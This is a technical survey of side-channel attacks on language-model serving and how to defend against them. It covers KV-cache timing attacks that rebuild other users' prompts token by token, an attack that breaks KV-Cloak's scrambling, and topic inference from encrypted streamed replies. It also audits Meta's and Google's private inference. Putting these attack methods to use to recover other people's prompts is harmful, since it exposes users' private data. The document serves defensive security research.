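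Metior can't discover new kinds of attack, and its scores are comparable only if the victims have the same number of possible patterns. It measures how well an attacker can tell access patterns apart, which isn't always the same as learning the secret. A language model has far too many possible prompts to list, but researchers could apply the method to a small set, such as prompts that differ only in the name of an illness. Nobody appears to have done so.

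Simulated probabilities are also only estimates. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more rigorous way to test attacks and defences that involve chance, without simplifying the processor. Its three case studies reached conclusions similar to those of earlier work, but with stronger statistical support.

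### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Obfuscuro, the system on which Obelix is based, shows how quickly a defence can become outdated. Like Obelix, it hid which block of code a program was running, and it made every block 64 bytes long so that a cache attack couldn't tell them apart. But blocks of the same size can contain different numbers of instructions, so a host that interrupts the program after every instruction can count them and identify the block.

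Wichelmann and colleagues tested the possible repairs one at a time. Giving every block the same number of instructions stopped an attacker from telling blocks apart by counting, but a slow division instruction still appeared at different positions in different blocks, and its delay could be used to identify them. In a test with 10,000 runs, the difference disappeared only when each position held the same type of instruction in every block. They acknowledge that an attacker with far more measurements might still find a difference.

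Tests on language models need the same care. Weiss and colleagues tested noisy traces only against a language model trained on clean ones. In Pothukuchi and colleagues' study, an attacker trained on the defended computer identified the right program 94 percent of the time despite random changes to power use.

A convincing test of an adaptive defence would let the attacker profile the server with the defence running, record the same prompt several times and use a language model to fill in missing text. The test prompts should also include random card numbers or API keys, which a language model can't guess from context.

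## How should serving software handle stored state and streamed replies?

A language-model service can leak its users' text even if no other program can observe its processors. The service keeps intermediate results from earlier prompts, which can make a later prompt run faster. It also sends each reply over the network in pieces, and an outsider can record their sizes and timing. Isolated cores, an oblivious tokenizer and a partitioned GPU don't stop either leak, so the serving software has to address both.

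### A fast reply can show that someone sent the same text

Many services keep a prompt's KV cache after the request ends. If another prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the stored results and computes only the rest, which shortens the time to first token (TTFT). Suppose an app starts every prompt with "You are a support assistant. Customer name:" followed by the customer's name. An attacker who sends this opening with "John Doe" and gets an unusually fast reply learns that someone recently sent a prompt about John Doe.

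In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured when this difference is large enough to detect. It grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs and busy servers.

The order of replies can reveal the same information. SGLang, a popular serving program, used to give priority to waiting requests that shared the longest opening with stored text. In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues used this order to rebuild other users' prompts one token at a time. Their attack, PromptPeek, uses a second language model to suggest likely next tokens, and the order of the replies shows which suggestion was right.

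They tested PromptPeek on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, running on one GPU.

| Type of prompt | Recovered completely | Share of text recovered | Average guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 93% | 2,183 |
| Role-playing instructions | 120 of 153 | 87% | 1,502 |
| Templates from an online marketplace | 56 of 180 | 64% | 4,843 |

The paper's 95 percent success rate for whole prompts includes partial recoveries. The guess counts in the table exclude filler requests, which the attack also needs. An attacker who already knows the template needs far fewer guesses. In one example, 60 requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height.

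Guessing one token at a time makes this attack practical. If each digit of a 16-digit card number is a token, the attacker needs at most 16 × 10 = 160 guesses, compared with 10^16 for the whole number at once. Wu and colleagues suggest giving priority only to requests that match several more tokens. If the attacker had to guess four digits at a time, the card number would take up to 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 guesses. vLLM, another popular serving program, stores text in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only whole blocks, which makes guessing harder still.

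Wu and colleagues ran their tests on a local server, whereas in a public cloud an attacker's request might reach a different machine from the victim's. SGLang also now serves requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal that PromptPeek used. An attacker can still observe the time saved by a match.

### Hiding the fast reply isn't enough

Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that a server can't hide a match by holding back the fast reply until a slow one would have been ready, because every request waiting behind the matching one still finishes earlier. On an idle vLLM server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can send those waiting requests too, and they don't need to contain any of the victim's text.

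The attacker's advantage is the share of stored texts correctly identified as stored minus the share of other texts wrongly identified as stored. A perfect attacker scores 1, and an attacker who picks at random scores 0. With the server at a quarter or half of its capacity and a 1,024-token text, the delay of the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19, while the delay of the requests behind it gave at least 0.98. A moderately busy server therefore offers less protection than measurements of time to first token alone suggest.

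The attack confirms whether someone sent a text that the attacker already has, but it doesn't reconstruct unknown prompts. On a busy server, it worked only for fairly long texts, of 256 tokens or more in the main tests. False alarms are also a problem when the attacker tries many texts. If only one candidate in 1,000 is stored, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only that at least 14 percent of positive results are correct. The attack is more useful when there are few candidates. In a test with a program that looks up passages to answer questions, the attacker correctly identified 85 to 97 percent of the time which of four passages the victim had retrieved.

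Random delays would have to be long to prevent this. Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the length of the match, to cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server. The advantage stayed above 0.98 when they tested the 20 milliseconds of noise that *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) had found sufficient in a simulation of PromptPeek.

Any speedup a user can notice also reveals information. Sun and Xiao proved that if users can't detect one another's text at all, they can't gain any speed from it. The provider can still benefit by skipping the repeated work and releasing every reply as late as if it had done that work. But it can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a safety margin to many steps.

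### Deciding who may share a cache

The more reliable approach is to limit sharing. vLLM lets a request carry a salt, an extra value that becomes part of the labels of its stored blocks. If *h* is a hash function, the labels are

*k*₁ = *h*(salt, block 1), *k*₂ = *h*(*k*₁, block 2), and so on.

Each label depends on the one before, so a different salt changes them all. The labels of users with different salts therefore never match, even if their prompts are identical, but colleagues who use the same salt can still share stored state.

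The slowdown from keeping each user's stored state separate depends on how much text users have in common. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that between 9 and 63 percent of stored text was reusable across users in three datasets. They designed SafeKV, which shares only text that it judges harmless. It first marks every new block as private. Simple rules and a small language model then check the block in the background, and the main model checks the difficult cases. These checks don't delay the reply, but other users can't reuse a block until it has passed.

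CacheSolidarity, the system by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses text rather than what the text means. Suppose one customer's prompt contains "John Doe" and another's has the same opening but a different name. The second customer can reuse the opening, and the system then flags the last shared block. Other users can no longer reuse what the first customer wrote after that block, so a later guess of "John Doe" is slow whether or not it is right.

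| Defence | What different users share | Increase in TTFT over full sharing | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | Nothing | 2–39% with Llama 2, up to 118% with DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing through stored text |
| Salts | Text sent with the same salt | Depends on the size of the groups | Matches within a group |
| SafeKV | Text judged harmless | 12% with Qwen3-235B, 34% with DeepSeek-R1 | Private text that the checks miss, and use of shared text |
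| CacheSolidarity | Common openings | Up to about 10% | Lucky first guesses, secrets in the first block, and the flags |

The percentages come from different workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. Pennas and colleagues compared the two selective systems, SafeKV and CacheSolidarity, on the same datasets, using their own version of SafeKV because its code wasn't public. SafeKV protected about 97 percent of prompts that contained private information, and CacheSolidarity about 96 percent. SafeKV missed phrases such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals an illness without naming it.

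CacheSolidarity's result is probably too favourable, because it covers only attacks in which the attacker observes their own guess. Sun and Xiao found that the flags reveal whether someone else has used a text, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when the server is so busy that fast and slow replies look alike, but the requests waiting behind a guess might still reveal a match then.

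A simpler compromise is to share stored state only for the instructions that an app's developer puts before every prompt. This keeps users' own text private without having to classify it. Chu and colleagues found this approach slightly faster than SafeKV in a test where all users had the same instructions of about 8,000 tokens.

### What services do by default

vLLM shares stored text among all users of a server unless their requests carry salts. Its developers added salts after a public vulnerability report in 2025. Commercial services usually separate customers, but they draw the boundary in different places, according to Pennas and colleagues.

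| Service | Who can share stored text |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Everyone on the server, unless salts differ |
| OpenAI | Members of one organization |
| Anthropic | Members of one workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of one project |

These boundaries protect companies from one another, but they don't separate the customers of an app that sends everyone's prompts through a single account, because the provider can't tell those customers apart. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend one salt for each group of people who trust each other, chosen by whoever knows who belongs in each group. For a medical app, that would usually mean a separate salt for each patient.

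### Scrambling the stored values

Salts don't protect against someone who can read the KV cache. The cache can take up about 1 MB per token, according to Wu and colleagues, so a 1,000-token conversation may need about 1 GB. Services often move this data to ordinary memory, disks or other servers, where an operator or intruder might copy it.

The stored state reveals almost as much as the text. In many models, the first layer's value vectors depend only on the token and the model's weights, so anyone with a public copy of the model can calculate the vector for every token in the vocabulary and look for matches in the stored state.

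KV-Shield, an early defence, rearranges the stored numbers using a fixed secret key. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) points out that an attacker who can submit chosen text and see the scrambled result can work out a fixed key. It proposes KV-Cloak, which adds fresh randomness to each block:

*C* = *SP*(*VM* + *A*).

*V* contains the block's vectors, one row per token. *M* mixes the numbers within each row, *A* adds a marker to one row, *P* shuffles the rows and *S* mixes the rows together. Only the shuffle *P* is new for each block. A block of 16 tokens has 16! ≈ 21 trillion possible shuffles.

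Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, showed that a prompt repeating one token reduces the number of possible results from 21 trillion to 16. All 16 rows are then the same before the marker is added, so shuffling them changes only the marker's position. By comparing these results, the attacker can calculate the secrets that KV-Cloak reuses and then unscramble other users' blocks.

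The attack recovered every token in the stored blocks of 3,000 real prompts, but not the order of the tokens. A language model then arranged the tokens into text with an average cosine similarity of 94.7 percent to the originals, measured on 602 of the prompts. In a separate test, the attacker picked the correct password, card number or similar secret from 100 candidates 97.5 percent of the time.

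The attacker must have access to the stored blocks and be able to submit prompts that the service scrambles with the same secrets it uses for the victim. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often both conditions hold in practice. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw. Giving each user different secrets would prevent an attacker from applying one user's results to another, but users couldn't easily share stored text.

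Yi and colleagues recommend standard authenticated encryption, which hides the data and detects tampering. *Shadow in the Cache* rejected full encryption as too slow for tens or hundreds of gigabytes. That may be too pessimistic for data that leaves the GPU, because confidential mode on an H100 already encrypts transfers to and from the CPU with only a small loss of speed. Moving large KV caches would add traffic, however. Encryption also wouldn't hide which requests reuse a block, so a service would still need to limit sharing.

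### Models that keep a running summary

Some newer models also carry forward a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues used GPU power readings to infer users' ages from this state. Unlike a KV cache, which has a separate entry for each token, a recurrent state combines information from many tokens in each number, so a service can't remove one sentence by deleting the entries for its tokens.

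Fu and colleagues also tested how much private information this state contains. They gave a simple classifier less than 0.2 percent of the state of a small Qwen model (8,192 of 4.7 million numbers), with each number at reduced precision. The classifier still identified a private fact with four possible values 84 to 89 percent of the time. It identified a secret word only 34 to 43 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

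The information faded but didn't disappear when the conversation moved on. After 24 turns about public topics, the classifier identified the private fact 42 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent in matching conversations that had never contained it. The test used invented people and short, controlled conversations, so real conversations may leak more or less.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues measured how much power a programmable chip used as it read the state. The chip did the same operations in the same order for everyone, but the attacker still identified the private fact for 51 of 64 people. This attack requires physical access to the chip.

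Services should protect a recurrent state as carefully as the original prompt. Fu and colleagues recommend clearing or recalculating the state at the end of each session. Deleting a private fact from the visible conversation isn't enough if the service keeps using the old state.

### How encrypted replies reveal their topic

Chatbots usually stream a reply as they write it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words but not the message's approximate length, because it adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each message. If a service sends one token per message, a message containing "diabetes" is five bytes longer than one containing "flu". An internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network can record these sizes without access to the server.

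In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such an observer could recognize a topic. They wrote 100 questions about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They mixed these with 11,716 questions on other subjects and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. The tests used phrasings that the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

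Each classifier's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent if it ranks every target conversation above all the others and was about 50 percent for guessing in these tests. The best classifier scored at least 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone gave at most 64 percent.

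A real observer would see very few conversations about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that, for 17 models, the observer could find 20 percent of these money-laundering conversations without a false alarm.

That estimate is fragile. When the observer tries to find half of the target conversations, the share of correct alarms for four of these models falls from 100 to 10.5 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would explain the drop, so the test was probably too small to show whether false alarms are as rare as one in 10,000. It also covered only one topic, with one question per conversation. The experiment shows that encrypted traffic reveals a lot about a conversation's topic, but not that mass surveillance would be accurate.

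### Padding, grouping and fake messages

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Injecting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

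Random padding hides the length of a single token but leaves the number and timing of messages unchanged. Its effect also averages out over a long reply. If each message gets 0 to 31 extra characters at random, the standard deviation of the padding is about 9 characters. Over 400 messages, the standard deviation of the average padding is less than half a character, so the observer can still estimate the average token length.

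Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most other models, and groups of five removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99 percent against them. Fake messages reduced the attack's size-based score from 90 to 72 percent for Grok 3 mini, but not for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

OpenAI now adds a field of random length to each piece of a streamed reply, and Microsoft does the same on Azure. Cloudflare had introduced this method earlier, in response to an attack that guessed replies from the lengths of their tokens. By November 2025, Mistral and xAI had also deployed fixes, but several other providers had declined or hadn't answered. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, think that padding probably makes current attacks impractical. That seems optimistic, because the attack still scores 92.9 percent with padding,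 which is higher than it originally scored against ten of the 28 models.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that a defence has to shape the whole pattern of traffic, because attackers combine sizes, timing and bursts. A server could, for example, send 64 bytes every 50 milliseconds and fill unused space with padding. An observer would then learn only how long the reply lasted. This would use about 1.3 KB per second before network overhead, which is little for a text chat. The main drawback is that text from a fast model would have to wait for the next message, which is why McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake messages.

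Turning off streaming also hides the pattern, but a 500-token reply from a model that generates 50 tokens per second would then take ten seconds to appear. The reply's total length would still be visible unless the server padded it to a standard size.

### Speculative decoding

Many services speed up replies with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The server can send several tokens at once if the draft is right, but may have only one to send if it is wrong. Predictable text therefore arrives in larger groups than surprising text, and an observer can see the difference.

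Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstracts of two papers on such leaks. In one, an attacker tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, a task where guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 77.6 to 100 percent across four drafting methods when the model's word choice was fairly predictable. With more random word choice, it fell to 24 percent for one method but stayed at 99.6 percent for another. The other paper describes attacks that could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language on ChatGPT and Claude.

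The first paper suggests padding the messages and combining tokens from several rounds of drafting. Sending text at a fixed rate would also hide which drafts succeeded. The server would still save computation, but predictable passages would no longer reach users faster.

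## Which measures have to be combined for each kind of deployment?

Each measure stops only a few leaks, so the right combination depends on the attacker. A laptop owner mainly has to worry about other programs on the machine, while the customer of a confidential cloud service has to worry about the operator.

The table rates ten measures against eight leaks. The ratings assume a dense model and are judgements based on the experiments described so far. A dash means the measure has no effect on the leak.

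| Measure | Shared pages | Same-core caches (SMT) | Shared last-level cache | Host page tracing | GPU contention | KV-cache timing | Packet sizes | Memory-bus probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private model copies, no deduplication | Blocked | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SMT off, core scheduling or dedicated cores | – | Blocked | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Partitioned last-level cache | – | – | Reduced | – | – | – | – | – |
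| Oblivious tokenizer, embedding and detokenizer | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | – | – | – | Reduced |
| Model on an unshared GPU | Reduced | – | Reduced | Reduced | Blocked | – | – | – |
| GPU partition (MIG) | – | – | – | – | Reduced | – | – | – |
| Confidential VM and GPU | Blocked | – | – | – | Reduced | – | – | Reduced |
| Separate KV cache for each user | – | – | – | – | – | Blocked | – | – |
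| Padding and fixed-rate streaming | – | – | – | – | – | – | Reduced | – |
| Locked and inventoried servers | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Reduced |

Oblivious code reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them, because an observer can still see how much text it processes. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) blocks leaks through shared pages because the host can't merge the CVM's encrypted pages with another tenant's.

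### Measures that depend on each other

Partitioning a cache does nothing against Flush+Reload while two programs still share the model's pages, so page sharing has to end first.

Turning off SMT on an untrusted host helps only if the customer can check the setting. Meta's Private Processing service, for example, runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside CVMs. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, recommended turning SMT off and having the app verify this, and Meta now does both.

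Oblivious lookups also need padding to hide the length of the text. Hess and colleagues suggest padding replies with a scheme called Padmé. For a message of *L* bytes, let *E* = ⌊log₂ *L*⌋ and *S* = ⌊log₂ *E*⌋ + 1. Padmé rounds *L* up to the next multiple of 2^(*E* − *S*). A 1,000-byte reply has *E* = 9 and *S* = 4, so it is rounded up to a multiple of 32, which gives 1,024 bytes. All replies of 993 to 1,024 bytes have this same padded length.

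Padmé padding adds little data, but it wouldn't stop the attack that worried the auditors. In their scenario, Meta employees train a model to give a far longer reply whenever a message contains certain keywords, then watch the network for long replies. With Padmé, a 10,000-byte reply would still look much longer than a 1,000-byte one. A strict maximum length, which the auditors also recommend, would limit the difference, and padding every reply to that maximum would remove it.

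### Measures that conflict

Moving a model to GPUs protects it from attacks on CPU caches but can expose it to other attackers. For example, a model too large for one GPU has to send data between several. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the links between its NVIDIA Hopper GPUs are unencrypted. Meta argues that the links' high speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them partly reduce the risk. The lack of equipment may not protect them for long, since the TEE.fail researchers tapped a memory bus for far less money than earlier estimates suggested.

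Reusing a KV cache saves time but can reveal earlier prompts. Meta turned off persistent KV caching, so its servers process the whole conversation again at every turn. If each of ten turns adds 500 tokens, the server processes 500 + 1,000 + … + 5,000 = 27,500 tokens, instead of the 5,000 it would process with reuse. The extra 22,500 tokens take 0.9 seconds of GPU time per conversation at the 25,000 tokens per second that Lee and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 on an H100. Ten questions about a 50,000-token document would take about 18 extra seconds, because the server would process the document nine more times.

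A separate cache for each user would avoid most of this work, but it conflicts with anonymity. Private Processing hides users' identities from its servers, so the servers can't group requests by user. The user's app could send a random salt with each request to keep the caches separate, but reusing the same salt would link that user's requests. A new salt for each conversation would probably be a reasonable compromise, though the server would then have to store private state between turns.

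Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. Meta exports GPU utilization and power draw from its CVMs at a time resolution it considers safe. Fu and colleagues inferred users' ages from GPU power readings, so an operator should test how much the exported readings reveal.

### A laptop with untrusted programs

The attacker here is an ordinary app or plug-in without administrator rights, often running under the same user account as the model. These measures are in order of value for cost:

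1. Run untrusted programs in a sandbox or under another account. Without this, a malicious program may be able to open saved conversations directly, which is much easier than a cache attack.
2. Turn off memory mapping and page deduplication. This blocks the attacks on embedding tables and costs little on a laptop.
3. Stop ordinary programs from reading hardware counters and power sensors.
4. Turn off SMT, if the processor has it. This blocks the detokenizer attack by Weiss and colleagues.

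Turning off SMT comes last because it can slow everything else on the laptop, though it may barely affect the model. Chrapek and colleagues got better performance when they hid each core's second thread from their CVM, because PyTorch runs only on the first thread by default. They ran PyTorch on server processors, so a laptop running llama.cpp could behave differently.

A laptop that runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on its CPU and reads memory at 50 GB per second would take roughly 96 seconds to generate a 300-token reply, plus perhaps 5 seconds to process the prompt. If turning off SMT makes prefill 25 percent slower but leaves decode unchanged, because decode mostly waits for memory, the total rises from 101 to about 103 seconds, an increase of less than 2 percent. If the model normally loads in 10 seconds, turning off memory mapping adds 1.7 seconds, based on the 17 percent increase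 that Gao and colleagues measured.

These measures don't prevent leaks through the cache that an Apple chip's CPU and GPU share, or through the running time that reveals an image's shape. An oblivious detokenizer would be better than turning off SMT, since it needs little memory and hardly slows the reply. But Lee and colleagues built theirs for HuggingFace's tokenizer library and vLLM, so the developers of llama.cpp and similar programs would have to add their own.

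### A CPU server shared by several tenants

In this case, the attacker rents a virtual machine on the same server as the victim, and both trust the provider. Suppose four tenants each run their own 16 GB copy of the same model on a quarter of the server's cores. The table lists the most cost-effective measures first.

| Measure | What it stops | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| No page sharing between virtual machines | Flush+Reload on the model | 48 GB of memory, for three extra copies |
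| Core scheduling or whole cores for each tenant | Attacks through SMT | About 1% of throughput |
| Partitioned last-level cache and memory | Most Prime+Probe attacks between cores | Up to 4% of throughput |

The 1 percent is an assumption, based on the idea that a busy tenant can usually fill whole cores by itself. The 4 percent is the overhead that Microsoft measured for its Marghera prototype on general cloud programs, so it may differ for a language model. If the losses multiply, throughput falls to 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 95 percent, and the provider needs about 5 percent more servers for the same work. In practice, the provider may need no extra memory, because many cloud providers already keep tenants' pages separate.

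Providers that run one serving program for all tenants, instead of one per virtual machine, also need a separate KV cache for each tenant. In Pennas and colleagues' tests, separate caches more than doubled the time to first token in the worst case. This could easily be the largest slowdown from any of the measures, but without separate caches, any tenant could test guesses about another's prompts.

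The remaining leaks are mostly in parts of the processor that nobody has thought to divide between tenants. A tenant also has to protect its model from untrusted programs inside its own virtual machine. For especially sensitive work, a dedicated host removes the other tenants, but a customer who needs only a quarter of the server would pay for all of it.

### A confidential VM whose operator the user doesn't trust

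The operator controls the host and can pause the CVM, trace its pages and record its network traffic. The GPU serves only this CVM. The first step is to make sure the app connects to the right machine, because side-channel defences are useless on a fake one.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how such checks can fail. Private Processing's attestation reports originally didn't include a fresh random number from the user's app, so someone who broke into one CVM and stole its keys could have reused its old report on a fake server indefinitely. The CVMs also didn't check the GPU's attestation, so a malicious device could have posed as a confidential GPU and logged the data. Meta fixed both problems before launch.

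After attestation, the measures in order of value for cost are:

1. Make the tokenizer and detokenizer oblivious, or run them on the user's device.
2. Run a dense model entirely on the GPU, including its embedding table, and don't skip neurons on the CPU.
3. Give each user or conversation a separate KV cache, or keep none between requests.
4. Pad requests and replies, and send streamed text at a fixed rate.
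5. Route requests through an independent relay, so the operator can't easily choose whose prompts to trace.
6. Keep the servers in locked enclosures and check that each attestation comes from a known machine.

The relay makes tracing less useful, though it doesn't remove any leak. An operator who wants one person's messages has to trace many people's requests and work out which came from that person. A prompt that contains names may still identify its author.

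Confidential mode reduces throughput by 4.4 to 7.5 percent for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on an H100, according to Chrapek and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues' oblivious tokenizer reduces it by up to 2 percent. If these losses multiply, the service loses about 6 to 9 percent of its throughput and needs 7 to 10 percent more GPUs. The tokenizer also needs a few gigabytes of ordinary memory. This estimate leaves out padding and repeated prefill. Repeated prefill could reduce throughput more than everything else if users often ask several questions about long documents.

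Services that search a document collection before answering need more protection. Chrapek and colleagues ran a complete system of this kind, including an Elasticsearch database, inside CPU TEEs with an overhead of about 7 percent. But a search reads different index entries for different words, much as a tokenizer does, and an oblivious tokenizer doesn't hide those reads. A hostile host might therefore use them to learn what the user asked.

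The operator can still see when someone sends a request. Lee and colleagues' tokenizer also reveals the length of each word through its merging loop. An operator with physical access might extract the attestation keys, and then none of the software measures would help.

### What Meta and Google promise, and what auditors tested

Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute, which processes data from users' phones, closely match this third deployment. Both companies have published their designs and commissioned outside audits.

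| | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Nobody else can see the messages, including Meta | Nobody else can see the user's data, including Google |
| Hardware | AMD CVMs and NVIDIA GPUs | AMD CVMs and Google's own accelerators, called TPUs |
| Cache and page-fault attacks | Auditors found a possible tokenizer leak but didn't try to exploit it | Auditors excluded the AMD platform from their review |
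| Length of replies | Visible when audited | Visible when audited |
| Stored data | Meta says it keeps no KV cache after a request | Google says it discards user data after the session |
| Who checks the servers' software | The user's app, using AMD's signature and a log signed by Cloudflare | Google's own systems, with outside inspection planned |

#### Meta

Hess and colleagues spent 12 engineer-weeks on Private Processing and reported 28 issues. Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed, including the tokenizer leak and the visible length of replies.

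The auditors found the tokenizer leak by reading the code of tiktoken, the library that Meta used. Tiktoken looked up pieces of text in a vocabulary hash table that used no secret key, so an observer could easily work out where each entry was. The earlier step, which splits the text into pieces, may leak too, because the characters it reads determine how it moves through a table of rules. Making only the vocabulary table oblivious wouldn't hide any leak from that step.

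Hess and colleagues suggested rearranging the hash table for every message or running the tokenizer in the WhatsApp app. Rearranging the table would stop the host from learning the layout in advance, but the host could still see when a message used the same entry twice. A long message would therefore resemble a simple substitution cipher, which a language model might be able to solve. Running the tokenizer in the app would remove its memory accesses from the server.

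The auditors rated the leak "informational", meaning that it posed no immediate risk, and Meta replied that it would keep following the research. That rating now looks too low, because TDXRay recovered whole prompts from a tokenizer in a CVM after the auditors delivered their first full draft in March 2025. TDXRay ran on Intel hardware, but AMD also excludes page monitoring from the attacks SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Meta later moved its models to vLLM, so it may now use a different tokenizer, but Lee and colleagues found the same kind of leak in the HuggingFace library they used with vLLM.

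Meta acknowledges in its white paper that AMD doesn't protect against attacks such as Prime+Probe, and says that other controls or suitable software can address them. Meta has put some of these controls in place by turning off SMT and enabling the Linux kernel's defences against Spectre, which had been off in the CVMs. Hess and colleagues didn't try cache, Spectre or physical attacks, so their audit doesn't show how well the controls work.

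Users can also reveal far more through web search than through a side channel. When a question needs current information, the model may send Meta up to five search queries in plain text, each up to 100 characters long, and Meta passes them to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the queries to the user and lets users turn the feature off.

#### Google

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a review of Google's service by the security company NCC Group. The reviewers found that Google's encryption didn't pad messages, so an observer could see the length of requests and replies. They considered this a minor leak on its own but recommended padding for especially sensitive uses.

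They also found that timing could reveal who sent a request, even though independent relays hide users' IP addresses. Someone who sees when a phone sends a request and when a server receives one may be able to match the two. Google replied that traffic from many users adds enough noise to make this difficult. That seems plausible at busy times, but Google gave no measurements, and matching would be easier when few people use the service.

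Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) doesn't discuss cache or page-fault side channels, or say where the tokenizer runs. If it runs in the AMD-based CVMs, the host could probably trace it unless Google wrote it to be oblivious. If it runs on the TPU machines, its exposure depends on what Google's own hardware leaks, which outsiders can't easily check.

The audit also qualifies Google's main promise. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design strongly protects against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still decide to extract user data. They considered this unavoidable because Google builds the TPUs and runs the system for deciding which servers to trust. Private AI Compute is therefore a weaker defence for users who distrust Google itself than for those who only distrust individual administrators.

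#### Apple and Anthropic

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips, so AMD's and Intel's published exclusions don't apply to it directly. Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference, written with the security company Pattern Labs, discusses design principles and risks but doesn't describe a finished service. Neither fact establishes whether a host can see memory accesses that depend on the text.

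#### Testing for the missing evidence

Companies that use AMD's CVMs can test for these leaks themselves. The *SNPeek* framework records side-channel traces from an AMD host while a private application runs. A company could run its tokenizer on pairs of prompts with the same length and word lengths, and check whether the traces differ. Publishing the results would give users evidence that neither audit provides.
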